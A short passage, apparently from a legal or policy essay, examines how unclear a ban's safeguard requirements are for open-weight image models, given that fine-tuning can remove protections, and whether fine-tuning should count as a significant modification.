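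This is a good answer to the charge that the ban goes too far, but a weaker one to the charge that nobody can tell what it requires. The uncertainty is greatest for open-weight models, because the best protections available for them are poor. If developers only have to match those protections, they could comply with one that somebody else can remove by fine-tuning. If the safeguard has to prevent the material reliably even after fine-tuning, no protection tested so far would qualify, and releasing a capable open image model could become illegal. Treating fine-tuning as a significant modification would avoid both results, but it would also free developers from responsibility for fine-tuning, which is how most shared likeness models are made.
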